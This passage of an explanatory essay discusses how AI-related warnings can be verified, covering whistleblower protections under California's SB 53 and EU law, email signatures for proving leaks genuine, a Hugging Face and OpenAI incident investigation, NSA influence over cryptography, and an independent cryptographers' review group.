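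SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. Frontier developers may not punish these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to California's attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on their reports. An engineer on another team who finds a worrying log would have to rely on more general laws, and SB 53 does not protect anyone who goes to a newspaper.

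European law covers more people, including contractors, former employees and job applicants. Since November 2025 the European AI Office has run an encrypted channel through which people can report violations anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Follow-up questions helped expose the delivery-app hoax. The EU's general whistleblower rules can also protect people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. But these rules cover only reports of breaches of the law, and an AI system can be dangerous without breaking any law.

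An insider who leaks emails may be able to prove that they are unaltered, because many mail servers add a signature to each message they send. Anyone can test this signature with a key that the sender's organisation publishes. In 2016 security researchers used such signatures to confirm that WikiLeaks had not altered some of the emails it published from John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. The signature shows that a company's server sent those exact words, but not whether the employee who wrote them was right.

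### Whether this only moves the trust elsewhere

A sceptic could object that each of these methods asks people to trust an institution instead of what they see, and that the institutions may be slow, self-interested or widely distrusted. There is a lot of evidence for this. The outside investigation came 41 days after Hugging Face's first post, far too late for an emergency. OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could study. The main source of technical guidance on the cryptographic weaknesses was the NSA, which, according to Soghoian, much of the field regards as a malicious actor.

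That distrust goes back to 2013, when leaked documents suggested that the NSA had put a secret weakness into an official method for generating random numbers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had approved the method, withdrew it the following year. Soghoian wants NIST to speak for the government in such cases, and outside cryptographers to be briefed and free to talk. But NIST published only one short statement in the first days of December, which named no algorithms. On 6 December, Reuters reported that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed getting a "first look" at future findings. If that happens, the NSA will have even more control over what others can confirm.

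The objection is weaker when the parties confirming a warning have different interests. A reader who distrusts OpenAI can still believe its admission, because Hugging Face had its own logs and strong reason to dispute a false account. The two companies would have to lie together, and each would risk being exposed by the other. The American and British agencies are allies who share secrets, so someone who distrusts one has little reason to be reassured by the other. Adding more institutions therefore helps only when they have separate evidence and wouldn't benefit from the same lie.

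People who examine the evidence themselves still have to trust others, because they can hardly tell good fakes from genuine items, and almost nobody could judge a proof about elliptic curves, the mathematics behind much of the web's encryption. Slow institutions can publish what they know in stages. Hugging Face warned its users within days, before it knew who had attacked it, and left the explanation for later. Some people distrust every institution involved, and no signature or investigation is likely to persuade them.

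When evidence must stay secret, having a group of independent experts review it might be the best available compromise. In late November, 21 cryptographers from universities, research institutes and companies formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that the members serve in a personal capacity, and that the group's website did not explain how they choose cases or whether they have any formal authority. The person who announced the group works at Anthropic but said it was independent of the company.

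The group soon reviewed a paper Anthropic had published on 30 November about the mathematics behind the newer standards. It judged the paper interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. Other experts could read the paper and disagree. If the group's members also see the secret weaknesses, the public will have 21 more people to trust, most of whom will have less to gain from the answer than the companies or the NSA.
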